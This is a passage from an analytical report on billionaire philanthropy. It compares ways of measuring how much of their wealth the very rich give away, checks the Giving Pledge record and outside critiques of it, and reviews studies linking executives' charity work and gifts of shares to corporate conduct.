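| Economic income | $452 million | 11.4% | 1.5% |
| Wealth | $8,015 million | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Economic income includes the owner's share of company profits, even the profits the company keeps, but leaves out most of the gain from rising share prices. The richest households gave almost eight times the national share when giving is measured against this income, but only about twice when it is measured against wealth, because they own so much relative to what they earn.

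Balkir and colleagues also treat giving as a "voluntary tax". Adding it to the taxes these households paid raises their total from 23.8% of economic income to 35.2%, above the 30.2% that Americans as a whole paid in tax. Unlike taxpayers, however, donors choose who receives their money.

The economist David Splinter objects that some Forbes fortunes belong to families who file several tax returns, according to Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay* (2025). He was criticising estimates of tax rates, but the objection also applies to giving. If relatives report some of a family's gifts on returns that were not matched to the fortune, the true share of wealth given is above 0.6%. It would have to be many times higher to change the overall conclusion.

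Wealth is a better measure than income for founders, for the same reason the 10% Pledge suits them badly. Income is better for most other people, whose wealth is often a house and a pension that they can't easily give away. Any comparison between the two groups is therefore a little unfair to one of them.

Among ordinary households, rich and poor give similar shares of income. In EconoFact's *Are Rich People Really Less Generous?* (2020), Benjamin Priday describes a study he did with Jonathan Meer that followed 10,665 US households from 2000 to 2016. The average share given ranged only from 1.44% to 2.01% across income groups. Without a correction for extreme cases, the poorest group would have appeared to give 33%, because it included retirees with large savings and little income.

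Meer and Priday (2021), in *Generosity Across the Income and Wealth Distributions*, tracked how donations changed as the same household's income rose. An increase from $60,000 to $70,000, about 17%, went with a 26% rise in donations. This suggests that richer people give more mainly because they can afford to, rather than because they were more generous to begin with.

The survey included only two households with incomes above $2 million, so Priday used published tax tables for the very rich. Households earning $2 million to $5 million gave 3.4% of their income on average, and those earning $10 million or more gave 8.6%. This increase is consistent with the 11.4% that Balkir and colleagues found at the very top, though the two studies define income differently.

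### When a gift counts

Forbes counts a gift only when the money reaches a charity, while the Chronicle and the tax returns count it when it enters a foundation. The difference is large for George Soros, the investor and founder of the Open Society Foundations. According to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026), he has committed $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984, and Forbes estimated in 2024 that $21 billion of it had reached charities. Forbes puts the share of his wealth he has given away at 76%, which implies that he still owns about $6.6 billion.

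If the full $32 billion counts as given, his share rises to 83%. Counting the unspent $11 billion as part of his wealth instead, on the view that a donor still controls the money in his foundation, lowers the share to 54%. The 83% figure better measures how much private spending he has given up, while the 54% figure is closer to what working charities have received and to how much control over the money he and his circle have given up.

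The giving share also falls when a donor's remaining stock rises in value. A founder who gives away half of a $10 billion holding has a giving share of 50%. If the other half then grows fivefold to $25 billion, the gifts still count as $5 billion, and the giving share falls to 17%. Similarly, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar lost Forbes's top score in 2025 after his net worth rose by $2.4 billion.

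Buffett's record shows the same effect over a longer period. *The True Givers* (Wentworth, 2026) reports that in 2006 he pledged Berkshire Hathaway shares worth $36.1 billion, about 85% of his wealth, to the Gates Foundation. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Buffett, Gates, and Bloomberg Give Largest Share of Wealth to Charity* (2017) reported that he had given away 71% of his wealth since 2000. By 2026 Forbes put the share at about 32%, even though he had kept giving every year. The two publications count differently, but much of the fall came from the rising price of his remaining shares.

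A low giving share is weak evidence against a founder's altruistic commitment if the fortune is new, and stronger evidence if the founder has been a billionaire for twenty years. Gifts in a single year are less sensitive to past rises in asset prices, but they depend on timing, since some donors give rarely and in very large amounts. An outsider judging a founder should look at both measures.

### What a gift of shares costs after tax

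Tax relief can cut the cost of a gift by more than half. Suppose a founder earns $400 million in 2026, mostly as pay, and has $100 million of listed shares that cost almost nothing to acquire. Selling the shares would incur federal capital gains tax of 23.8% and leave $76.2 million. Giving them to a public charity would avoid that tax and give the founder a deduction against other income.

Two new limits on the deduction took effect in 2026, according to the newsletter Wyde. Donors can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and top earners save at most 35 cents in tax for each dollar deducted. Here the first $2 million is not deductible, and deducting the other $98 million saves $34.3 million. Selling would have left the founder with $76.2 million and giving leaves $34.3 million, so the $100 million gift costs the founder $41.9 million.

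The cost of the gift depends on what the founder would otherwise have done with the shares. A founder who never meant to sell gives up $100 million of shares and saves $34.3 million in tax, for a net loss of $65.7 million. For many founders, the deduction would save only about $19 million, because their income comes mainly from selling shares, which the government taxes at a lower rate than pay. The gift would then cost them about $58 million compared with selling the shares.

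The tax deduction hardly matters for gifts in the billions. A donor who gives shares to a public charity can deduct no more than 30% of a year's income, and can carry the rest forward for five more years. A founder with an income of $400 million a year could therefore deduct at most $720 million of a $10 billion gift. For gifts to a private foundation, the limit is 20% of income. If the company is still private, a founder who gives shares to a foundation can usually deduct only what the shares originally cost, which is one reason to wait until the company is listed before giving.

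An opinion article in Fortune (2020) argued that most of what billionaires give away is the public's money, because tax benefits could reach 70% of a gift or more. The article predates the new limits, and the 70% figure was probably always too high for the largest gifts. Tax relief does make a gift weaker evidence of altruism, since a selfish founder then needs a smaller gain in reputation to make giving worthwhile. But it doesn't make giving profitable in itself, since a founder who cares only about money does better by keeping or selling the shares in every version of the example.

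Buffett admitted to a reporter that he had "never given up a meal, a movie, a vacation trip" to make his gifts (Fowler, 2026, *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*). He said the money had no utility for him, and called people who give up necessities to donate "the true givers".

### The technology fortunes

The table compares six people whose wealth comes from technology companies, with Soros as a benchmark. The figures for the five founders come from ProPakistani (2026), whose percentages follow Forbes's formula. Scott's figures come from Fortune's report, and Soros's remaining wealth is calculated from his giving share.

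| Donor | Source of wealth | Current wealth | Lifetime gifts | Giving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Soros | Investing | about $6.6 billion | $21 billion | 76% |
| MacKenzie Scott | Amazon | $37 billion | $26 billion | 41% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Facebook | $213 billion | $6.1 billion | 2.8% |
| Sergey Brin | Google | $249 billion | $5.1 billion | 2.0% |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $250 billion | $4.7 billion | 1.8% |
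| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | $162 billion | $0.2 billion | 0.1% |
| Larry Page | Google | $270 billion | $0.1 billion | 0.03% |

Scott and Bezos make the most useful comparison because both fortunes consist largely of Amazon shares, so a rising share price can't explain the difference in their giving. To have given away the same share of his fortune as Scott, Bezos would have had to give about $105 billion. Giving away shares may also reduce his influence over Amazon, since the shares carry votes and he still chairs the company, whereas Scott has no such role to protect. That might explain why he has kept a large stake, but it is a poor explanation for giving away less than 2% of his fortune.

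Scott also gives unusually fast. In 2025 she gave away about 16% of her wealth, measured as her current wealth plus that year's gifts, compared with the 0.6% a year that Balkir and colleagues found for the richest households. She still has almost $37 billion because Amazon's share price has risen so much. To give away a fast-growing fortune, a donor has to give more each year than the amount by which it grows, which very few donors do.

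Brin and Page founded the same company and have similar fortunes, yet Brin's recorded gifts are roughly fifty times as large. Differences in wealth, industry or the age of the fortune can't explain the gap. It could reflect a difference in character, or Page may give in ways that Forbes can't track. Huang's low giving is easier to explain because much of his fortune is recent, though $200 million is only about 0.1 percent of his $162 billion.

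Gates is among the large givers. He and Melinda French Gates both had Forbes's top score in 2025, meaning each had given away at least 20% of their wealth. Fortune (2025) reported that his estimated net worth fell by $51 billion that July because of his giving, which moved him from fifth to twelfth on a list of billionaires. But the Chronicle recorded only $3.7 billion of gifts from him in all of 2025, so most of the $51 billion was probably a correction for earlier gifts. If estimates of such a closely watched fortune can be wrong by that much, giving shares for more private people must be very rough.

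Age explains part of the gap between Soros and the founders. Soros is in his nineties and has been giving for four decades, while Zuckerberg is in his early forties. But Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and is the same age, reached the top score in 2025 after giving more than $3.9 billion. Signing the Giving Pledge is a poor guide to how much someone has given so far, since Zuckerberg signed it and Soros never did.

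Media rankings may reward giving more in future. In April 2026, Randall Lane of Forbes presented "True Net Worth", a measure of how much billionaires give away, according to Good Good Good's *Forbes announces 'True Net Worth' to track how much billionaires give away*. If people come to care about this measure as much as they care about the list of the rich, it may reduce the loss of status from giving that Ted Turner complained about.

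### Gifts that leave no record

Some gifts never reach the public record. Forbes found no information on giving by 31 members of its 2025 list. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Many Forbes 400 Billionaires Gave Big in 2016?* (2017) says some billionaires are missing from its ranking because they give anonymously or choose not to disclose their gifts. Donor-advised funds also hide who paid for each grant, and foundation filings appear a year or two late.

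However, hidden gifts are unlikely to raise the giving share much for the largest fortunes. To reach a share of 10%, Page would need to have given away $30 billion, more than Scott has given in total. Page is a director of Google's parent company and must report gifts of its shares, so a transfer that large would be very hard to conceal. He could have given a few hundred million dollars in secret, which would be a lot of money for charities but would barely change his share.

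Limited liability companies are harder to account for. Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan work mainly through one, and Forbes's estimate would miss any grants it keeps private. The estimate would also leave out the company's investments and lobbying, even when they advance the same causes, because they don't count as charity.

Bequests are the largest omission from records of lifetime giving. American charities received $62 billion from bequests in 2025, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). That included $3.1 billion from Paul Allen's estate, seven years after his death. *Patterns of Giving by the Wealthy*, which matched estate tax returns to earlier income tax returns, found that most wealthy people left nothing to charity. Those who did leave money to charity left far more than they had given in their last years.

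In Balkir and colleagues' data on the Forbes 400, the estates of unmarried members who died were reported for tax at only 39% of Forbes's estimate of their wealth. Deductions, mainly for gifts to charity, removed 55% of that. Charitable bequests therefore came to at most about a fifth of the wealth Forbes had estimated. This figure is rough because it rests on few deaths, and it leaves out married people, who can pass everything to their spouses untaxed. Still, it suggests that bequests add a good deal to what the richest Americans give, but that most of their wealth doesn't go to charity even at death.

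Buffett is an exception. He left about 99% of his remaining fortune to charity, and Fowler reports that it will go to four foundations run by his three children, who have until the end of 2034 to distribute it. Fowler estimates that leaving more than $150 billion this way avoids up to $60 billion of estate tax. Buffett's giving share has just risen from about 32% to 99% if a gift counts when it enters a foundation, but it hasn't changed yet if a gift counts only when a working charity receives the money.

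## How often giving pledges are kept

Most Giving Pledge signers whose giving has been measured have not yet given away half their wealth. Of the American signers who have died, fewer than half seem to have done so. These are outsiders' estimates, because the organisers don't track what signers give. Most of the evidence comes from *The Giving Pledge at 15* by Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), a critical report from the Institute for Policy Studies.

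Collins and colleagues counted 256 signers, 194 of them in the United States, treating each person, couple or family that signed together as one signer. They estimated lifetime gifts from foundations' tax returns, press reports and lists published by Forbes and the Chronicle of Philanthropy, counting payments rather than promises wherever they could. They counted gifts to a signer's own foundation in full. They considered a pledge fulfilled if the signer's giving share reached 50%.

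The report gives results for only two groups: the 32 Americans who signed in 2010 and were still billionaires, and the 22 American signers who had died. Fortune's (2025) headline about "only 9 of the 256" was misleading because the nine, one living couple and eight dead signers, were out of these 54. The report has no overall count for the other 202, who include MacKenzie Scott, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

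### Signers who are still alive

Of the 57 Americans who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010, 14 had died by 2025 and 11 had dropped below a billion dollars. The 32 who were still billionaires were worth $908 billion, 283% more than in 2010, or 166% more after inflation. Only three had become poorer. The report describes the increase as almost 19% a year, which is 283 divided by 15, but the compound rate is a little over 9% a year. To stop their fortunes growing, the 32 would have had to give away roughly 9% of their wealth every year on top of what they gave.

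Only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half of their wealth. John Arnold made his money as an energy trader, and the couple had given away $4.76 billion and kept $2.93 billion, a share of 4.76 / (4.76 + 2.93), or 62%. They fall below half if money counts only once it leaves the donor's foundation. Forbes counts it that way and puts them at just over 40%, according to Schleifer (2026), in the New York Times article *The Billionaire Backlash Against a Philanthropic Dream*.

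Together the 32 had given away 17.8% of their wealth. That is far from half but almost four times the 4.6% that Forbes found for the 400 richest Americans. Part of the difference comes from the institute's more generous way of counting, and much of the rest comes from the pledge's founders, Buffett, Gates and French Gates. The institute's figures imply a share of about 12% without them.

Signing may not have caused any of this giving, since the pledge probably attracted people who were already generous. But if signers give more than other billionaires, signing is evidence of generosity whether or not it changed anyone's behaviour. It is weak evidence about any one person, though. For example, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, signed in 2010 and by 2025 had given away about $1 billion, or 0.6%, of a fortune worth more than $160 billion.

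These figures exclude the 11 signers who were no longer billionaires, seven of whom fell below $1 billion largely because they gave so much away. Leaving them out makes the signers as a whole look richer and less generous than they are. David and Barbara Green, the founders of the craft-shop chain Hobby Lobby, gave ownership of the company to a charity in 2022. By the report's rough estimate, they had also given away about $2 billion in other gifts. With less than $1 billion left, they would have given away more than two thirds of their wealth even without counting the company. So the claim that only one living couple has fulfilled the pledge appears to be wrong on the report's own estimates.

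The report's method also undervalues early gifts of shares. Between 2001 and 2016, the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife put $34 million into their foundation, largely in shares of fast-growing companies such as Google and Amazon. The foundation has since granted an estimated $583 million. The method misses most of what charities received because it values each gift on the day the donor made it, yet it values the shares the Doerrs kept at today's price.

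None of the living signers has broken the pledge, because they can still keep it by will. In *My Philanthropic Pledge*, Buffett (2010) promised that more than 99% of his wealth would go to philanthropy "during my lifetime or at death". By the institute's figures for 2025, he had given about 25%, so he was failing its test. He died in December 2026 with more than $156 billion in shares still to be given away, according to Hanson (2026) in *What will happen to Warren Buffett's fortune?*. If they all reach his family's foundations as planned, he will have kept the largest pledge that has come due for any signer so far, even though he never passed the institute's test while alive.

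The institute's summary calls the pledge "unfulfilled, unfulfillable". "Unfulfilled" is a fair description of the living signers for now, but they can still keep the pledge. Since they cannot break it before they die, it is also very hard to check. Tom Tierney, who advises wealthy donors and sits on the Gates Foundation's board, told the Times that most of the signers he knows plan to leave the bulk of their giving until after death. The signers who have already died are therefore the better test of whether the pledge is kept.

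### Signers who have died

Eight of the 22 Giving Pledge signers who have died had given away at least half of their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) lists them. The best known is Chuck Feeney, who made his fortune from duty-free shops, gave away all $8 billion and lived in a modest apartment in San Francisco. His foundation closed in 2020 after paying out everything it had.

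The report says that eight signers kept the pledge and the other 13 fell short, which leaves out one of the 22. Because the Chronicle names all eight who succeeded, the mistake is probably in the 13. If the missing signer did keep the pledge, the rate rises only from 36% to 41%. The report also values the fortunes of all 22 at $43.4 billion but those of just the 14 who had signed in 2010 at $59 billion, an error that is harder to explain.

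The formula is a bigger problem because it penalises people who give by will. It divides a signer's total gifts, including bequests, by the sum of those gifts and the signer's wealth at death. Bequests come out of wealth at death, so the denominator counts them twice. Someone who gave nothing while alive and left a whole $4 billion fortune to charity would score 4 / (4 + 4), or exactly 50%. Someone who left 90% of the same fortune would score 47% and fail.

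The table uses the report's estimates but adds only lifetime gifts to wealth at death. Paul Allen's bequests include the $3.1 billion his estate gave in 2025.

| Signer | Wealth at death | Gifts while alive | Left to charity so far | Share given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T. Boone Pickens | $0.5 billion | $1.0 billion | Unknown | At least 67% |
| Barron Hilton | $4.5 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 62% |
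| David Rockefeller | $3.3 billion | $1.0 billion | $0.7 billion | 40% |
| Paul Allen | $20 billion | $2.0 billion | $4.1 billion | 28% |
| George Mitchell | $3.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.4 billion | 17% |

The report seems to have applied its formula inconsistently. Its figures of about a third for Rockefeller and 17% for Mitchell match the printed formula, but that formula would have given Hilton a failing 43% instead of the reported 77%. The corrected version doesn't change which of these five passed, but some of the other signers whom the report counts as failures may have kept the pledge. Others could still keep it, because their estates are unsettled. Allen died in 2018, and his estate would have to give roughly $5 billion more for him to reach half.

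Some signers also look more generous than they were. Pickens, an oil and hedge fund investor, had a fortune of $4 billion at its peak in 2007 but lost much of it. If he had died with that fortune, his $1 billion in gifts would have been only 20% of his gifts and estate combined. Signers can also raise the share they appear to give by moving money to heirs first. Albert Lee Ueltschi, who made his money in aviation safety, signed the pledge in 2012, a month before he died, but had already put about half of his assets into trusts for his heirs.

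Ueltschi's will is unusually clear evidence about motive. One provision would have left nothing to charity if the US had no estate tax when he died. The tax lapsed in 2010 but was back in force when he died in 2012, and he gave about $400 million during his life and through his will. He had also supported charities that fight blindness for much of his life, so he may have cared about the cause but still preferred to leave the money to his heirs if there was no estate tax.

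The institute estimates that signers who have died gave away an average of 43% of their wealth. In tax data on members of the Forbes 400 who died unmarried, charitable bequests came to at most about a fifth of their estimated wealth. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first includes lifetime gifts and counts small and large fortunes equally. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that signers give more than other very rich people, even though many miss the target.

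Twenty-two people are too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample of signers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 57%. But most were old when they signed and few had founded technology companies, so 8 in 22 is a poor basis for forecasting what much younger donors, such as Anthropic's founders, will do. The result also depends on whether one counts people or dollars. When Buffett died, he left several times as much money as all 22 put together. If his children carry out his plan, the signers who have died will have given most of the money they promised, even though most of them fell short individually.

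### What the foundations did with the money

The original signers gave $164 billion to private foundations, about 80% of their gifts, and some of that money has since left the foundations. In 2023 the foundations of the living original signers held $120 billion, and those of the dead signers held $12.9 billion. At least $31 billion must therefore have left, even if the foundations' investments had earned nothing. Adding the $37 billion that never went through a foundation or a known donor-advised fund brings the amount outside the foundations to at least a third of all their gifts.

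Signers' foundations also seem to pay out faster than most. The living original signers' foundations paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets in 2023. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 5.1% in 2024 at the 144 American foundations with more than $1 billion, barely above the legal minimum. Some of the difference may be due to size, since a few large grants can empty a small foundation.

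A foundation's payout doesn't always go to a working charity. The hedge fund manager Paul Singer signed the pledge in 2013, and 73% of his foundation's grants over the next decade went into donor-advised funds, where outsiders can't trace the money. Salaries also count towards a foundation's legal minimum payout. The foundation of AOL co-founder Steve Case and his wife Jean made about $900,000 of grants over five years and paid its trustees and five best-paid staff about $1.6 million. The Cases say they prefer to invest in businesses that do some social good, but these investments don't count towards the pledge.

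### The replies

The pledge's organisers haven't published figures that would refute the report. A spokeswoman told the Chronicle that the pledge had "helped create new norms of generosity" and that each signer gives in their own way. According to *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026), Taryn Jensen, who runs the pledge, said that many signers have met their commitments and others are working towards them. She may be right, but she didn't say how many. Officials have long worried about seeming to nag members, the Times reported, which helps to explain why nobody counts how many have met their commitments.

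Buffett told the Times in March 2026 that he considered the pledge "quite a success". In an official Giving Pledge announcement in May 2025, Melinda French Gates said its members had inspired "more and smarter giving". She was less positive that December, when she told Wired that some signers were giving on a massive scale while others "are trying or aren't ready to", and that she wished the pledge had been more successful.

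There is little sign of a new norm of giving among billionaires in general. Signers made up about 14% of American billionaires in 2010 and about 13% in 2025. An earlier review in the Chronicle of Philanthropy found no evidence that the very rich had started giving more, and cited an estimate that families with at least $500 million gave away about 1.2% of their assets in 2017. The pledge may have changed its signers' behavior, but comparing them with other billionaires can't separate the pledge's effect from the signers' character.

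The institute has an interest in the result because it campaigns for higher taxes on wealth, and evidence that voluntary giving has failed supports that campaign. In its summary of the report, it recommends these taxes as the answer to the pledge's "core problem". But it also put its data online for anyone to check. Chuck Collins, the lead author, who gave away his own inheritance in 1986, blames the signers less than the report's tone suggests. He told the Chronicle that fortunes are growing faster than their owners give them away, and that this is "not the fault of the billionaires".

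Rising share prices can explain why some signers give a lot and still get richer, but not why others give almost nothing. Although higher prices make it harder to give away half a fortune, they also make any particular sum easier to give.

### The backlash of 2025 and 2026

Open withdrawals from the pledge are rare, but signing has become less common. Schleifer counted 113 new signers in the first five years, 72 in the next five and 43 in the five after that. These total 228, so they must omit some of the institute's 256. Only four people signed in 2024, but 14 signed in 2025, including Craig Newmark of Craigslist and Drew Houston of Dropbox.

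Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, has been trying to speed up the decline. He never signed the pledge, and says he has privately urged about a dozen signers, including Musk, to withdraw. By Thiel's account, he warned Musk that the money would go to left-wing nonprofits chosen by Bill Gates, and Musk answered, "What am I supposed to do—give it to my children?" (Coacci, 2025, *Peter Thiel says he warned Elon Musk to ditch donating*). The warning was inaccurate, because the pledge lets signers choose their own causes and control the money until they give it.

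Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, signed the Giving Pledge in 2019, but his letter disappeared from its website in mid-2024. The organisers said he had left voluntarily, and he has never explained why. Before him, the only signers to leave were a few people caught up in scandals, such as Sam Bankman-Fried.

Ellison changed his pledge without withdrawing it. In 2025 he said he was "amending" his commitment so that he could fund his own research institute and for-profit ventures (Shibu 2026, *Warren Buffett Defends the Giving Pledge as 'Billionaire Backlash' Grows*). Money for for-profit ventures doesn't count towards the pledge, but his original letter is still on the Giving Pledge website. If signers can redefine their pledges as they go, outsiders will find it very hard to say that any of them has broken one.

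The economist Cowen (2026) called the retreat good news, and Thiel and his allies argue that billionaires give back by building successful businesses. A founder can sincerely believe this, but a selfish founder would also find it convenient to say, so we can infer little about founders' motives from their making the argument.

Thiel told the Times that quitting "feels very, very dangerous" and that people "feel blackmailed" into staying on the list. He is not a neutral source, but his account suggests that openly withdrawing damages a signer's reputation. Failing to give does much less damage because nobody tracks the donations. A signer who has lost interest does best to stay on the list and not give, so the small number of withdrawals is poor evidence that the others still intend to give.

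The backlash may have made new signatures slightly stronger evidence of altruism. Tierney said that people who give large sums are now more likely to be criticized than praised. If so, signing does less for a founder's reputation than it did in 2010, and fewer people will sign for that reason. Refusing to sign is also weaker evidence of selfishness, because a generous founder might now stay away for political reasons or to avoid attention.

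A donor can keep an overall promise to give and still break a promise to a particular charity. Buffett promised in 2006 to give the Gates Foundation shares every year for life, and it received more than $47 billion. In July 2026 he left it out for the first time. *Warren Buffett breaks from a 'lifetime' pledge to the Gates Foundation* (Lake, 2026) linked the change to the fallout from Gates's ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Buffett called those ties "distasteful", but said he made the change because his children were ready to distribute his wealth. The money still went to charity, but his earlier promise gave the foundation no claim to it.

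### Promises that bind and promises that don't

Charities often collect revocable pledges, although some donors never pay. In *The Pledging Puzzle*, the economists James Andreoni and Marta Serra-Garcia argue that such pledges are useful because they sort donors by motive. People who want to give can pay now, while a pledge appeals to those who mainly want to avoid saying no, because they can agree today and back out later. In the economists' experiment, people who were offered the option to pledge did sort themselves this way, and thanking those who pledged made them significantly less likely to renege.

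A small example shows what a binding contract would change. Suppose three founders each gain admiration worth 3 units by signing a pledge. The first values giving the money 2 units more than keeping it, the second 1 unit less, and the third 5 units less.

| What happens to a founder who breaks the promise | Who signs | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | The first |
| A loss of reputation worth 2 | All three | The first and second |
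| A court makes them pay | The first and second | The first and second |

All three founders sign a revocable pledge, so outsiders can't tell them apart until the money is due. The third founder won't sign a binding pledge, so outsiders learn something from a signature right away. The Giving Pledge is close to the case in the table's first row. Its deadline is the signer's death, after which losing their reputation can't hurt them.

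Members of Founders Pledge, a charity that works with entrepreneurs, sign a legally binding commitment to donate a share of what they personally receive when they sell their company. They agree to the share and the timing before they are rich, when they can't know how large the gift will be. But each founder chooses the share, and giving 5% of a sale is a far smaller sacrifice than giving half of a fortune. A founder who never sells may never owe anything. Outsiders need to know the percentage and the terms to judge how strong the pledge is as evidence of altruism.

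The 10% Pledge has no legal force, but it falls due every year, so a signer can't put it off until death. It is hard to tell from the totals Giving What We Can publishes how many signers keep it. The roughly $80 million recorded each year includes gifts from people who never signed. If the roughly 10,000 signers gave all of it, they would average $8,000 each, a tenth of an $80,000 income. That average could be high even if many signers had lapsed, because a few rich donors can make up for hundreds who give nothing. It could also be too low, because recording gifts is optional and some signers who keep the pledge never log theirs.

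## Whether executives who give run their companies differently

Chief executives who take part in charities tend to run companies that treat their staff slightly better and keep slightly more honest accounts. The differences are too small to infer much from about any one founder, and the studies mostly looked at seats on charity boards, which require time but not necessarily money. But in research on large gifts of shares, a minority of donors appear to have timed their gifts to profit from bad news that the public had not yet heard.

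If vain and altruistic donors both ran honest companies, a record of giving would be a useful sign of how executives behave, whatever their motive. But people who behave well for the sake of their reputation may stop when nobody can see them, so motive still matters for predicting decisions made in private.

### Chief executives on charity boards

Feng, Ge and colleagues (2021) provide the broadest evidence in *CEOs’ Prosocial Behavior, Their Careers and Corporate Policies*. They used BoardEx, a database of executives' careers and outside activities, and called chief executives "prosocial" if it linked them to at least one organisation that the IRS classes as charitable, such as Habitat for Humanity. About 28% of the 41,205 chief executives whose careers they studied met this test. The most common role was a seat on the charity's board, which is generally unpaid.

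The researchers then compared listed companies from 1992 onwards, adjusting for size, industry, financial performance and other differences. They also adjusted for whether the chief executive belonged to non-charitable organisations, since able or sociable people may join more organisations of every kind. *Prosocial CEOs and Accounting Information Quality* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used the same measure to study accounting irregularities, meaning errors serious enough that investors should no longer rely on the original accounts.

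| Outcome | Companies with prosocial chief executives, compared with others | Typical level or spread |
|---|---|---|
| Senior executives under 50 who leave within a year | 1.1 percentage points lower | Average of 17.5% for all ages |
| Rating for treatment of employees | 0.07 higher | Standard deviation of 1.18 |
| Rating for social responsibility | 0.21 higher | Standard deviation of 2.31 |
| Customer satisfaction, from 0 to 100 | 0.5 higher | Average of 76.7 |
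| Accounting irregularities | 1.2 percentage points lower | Average of 7.6% |

All five differences favour the prosocial chief executives, but none is large. If the social responsibility ratings follow a bell curve, a company with a prosocial chief executive has about a 53% chance of outscoring one without. Feng and colleagues call the accounting result economically significant because the difference of 1.2 percentage points is 16% of the 7.6% rate of irregularities. For judging one person, it is more useful to know that companies avoided irregularities about 93% of the time under prosocial chief executives and about 92% of the time under the others.

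The result for departing executives is the least reliable. The researchers found no significant difference among executives of all ages, and found one only when they looked separately at those under 50. They had a sensible reason to split the sample, since few older executives who leave join another company, but doing so after a null result makes a chance finding more likely.

A considerate company might choose a considerate chief executive, who would then get credit for a culture that already existed. To test this, the researchers looked at companies that changed chief executive. Employee ratings and customer satisfaction tended to fall after a change, but they fell less when a prosocial successor replaced someone who wasn't prosocial. The effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the successor had arrived two years earlier, which suggests that these companies weren't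 already improving. The accounting result also held when the previous chief executive had died or fallen ill. Even then, a board chose the successor, and it may also have wanted new policies.

Charities may prefer to invite the heads of well-run companies, which would reverse cause and effect. BoardEx rarely records when someone joined a charity, so the researchers compared its 2013 and 2019 editions to find people who were involved before they became chief executives. The results mostly held in this sample, which was about half the size of the original.

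Ge argued in the Foster School of Business' *New Research* that board seats show real commitment because chief executives are so busy. But the seats may also bring rewards. In the 2021 paper, prosocial people became chief executives about 1.4 years sooner than others, and the average wait was 22 years. If charity work speeds up promotion, ambitious people have a selfish reason to do it. *Prosocial CEOs, corporate policies, and firm value* (2024), the published version of that paper, says it doesn't try to separate the motives.

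The link between chief executives' charity involvement and honest accounts was stronger for charities that directly help people in need, such as the American Red Cross, than for charities such as art museums. A museum board probably offers at least as much prestige, so this pattern fits concern for others better than social climbing.

The main weakness of these studies for judging founders is that they didn't measure how much executives gave. A founder who gave $5 billion directly to working charities without joining any of them would count as non-prosocial, while one who sat on a charity's board and gave nothing would count as prosocial.

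### Frugality and traffic tickets

Some admirers also treat a modest way of life as a sign of good character. In *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015) tested this by recording which chief executives and finance chiefs owned luxury goods and which had broken the law outside work. Executives who had broken the law were more likely to commit accounting fraud. Luxury owners were no more likely to commit it themselves, but their companies had looser controls and more fraud by other insiders.

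These are correlations, and they might arise because a careless board both hires a rule-breaker and fails to supervise the accounts, but they are still useful for prediction. Dey (2022) reported that even minor traffic tickets were associated with more fraud, insider trading and other risky business activity. Breaking small rules therefore helped predict breaking large ones. Living simply did little to predict a person's own honesty, so a founder's cheap car is poor evidence that the founder will report problems truthfully.

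### Gifts of shares before bad news

The tax deduction for a gift of shares usually depends on the market price on the day of the gift, so an executive who knows bad news is coming can save more tax by giving before it comes out. Selling the shares then would be illegal, but the law on gifts is less clear and regulators have seldom enforced it.

Yermack (2008), in *Deductio ad absurdum*, studied 150 gifts of at least $1 million each that 89 chairmen and chief executives made to their own family foundations between mid-2003 and the end of 2005. The gifts totaled about $670 million. On average, the company's share price rose about 3% relative to the market in the month before the gift, peaked on the reported date, and fell about 3% in the month after. Many of the donors had founded their companies, and the sample included Larry Ellison and Intel's Andrew Grove, though Yermack doesn't say whose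 gifts were well timed.

Most of the donors probably did not time their gifts. Shares did worse than the market after about 60% of the gifts and better after about 40%. Yermack estimated from this that about one gift in five was strategically timed. If the other 80% were made at random, half of them would also precede a fall by chance, which brings the total to 60%. If the timed gifts account for the whole average fall, each preceded a drop of about 15% and saved its donor roughly $150,000 in tax on a typical gift of $3 million.

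That saving is too small to explain why anyone would give away $3 million. These donors may have cared about their causes and still taken an unfair advantage when they saw one.

Some donors may also have backdated their gifts. Outside December, when many people give for ordinary tax reasons, the gifts looked better timed the longer the donor took to report them. A donor who reports late can look back over several weeks and pick the day with the highest share price. Yermack found no such link for executives' gifts to other recipients.

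The foundations kept most of the shares. The median foundation held 58% of its assets in the donor's company, so the donor could keep voting those shares while deducting their value. Executives can also report transfers within their families as gifts in securities filings. Yermack found that for every dollar of stock that executives gave to charities and other outsiders in large gifts, they moved almost five dollars to family trusts, partnerships and relatives.

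In *Insider Giving*, Avci, Schipani and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among people who own more than 10% of a company but don't help to run it. They examined 9,858 gifts of shares, worth about $50 billion, made between 1986 and 2020. Relative to the market, share prices rose by about 6% in the year before a gift and fell by about 4% in the year after. Shareholders of this kind showed almost no foresight when buying and selling, so general skill at predicting prices is unlikely to explain the pattern.

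Avci and colleagues think the main cause is executives passing inside information to large shareholders, because share prices kept falling after the donors had reported their gifts. But prices rose by about 3% after gifts reported within two days, and fell by 5% or more after gifts reported later. If leaks are the main cause, the donors who received them must also have been slow to report.

At the time, a donor could lawfully wait more than a year to report a gift, so whether a donor reported promptly seems to have distinguished straightforward donors from opportunistic ones better than the gift itself did. Today's two-day deadline makes it much harder to falsify a gift's date, but donors can still give just before bad news.

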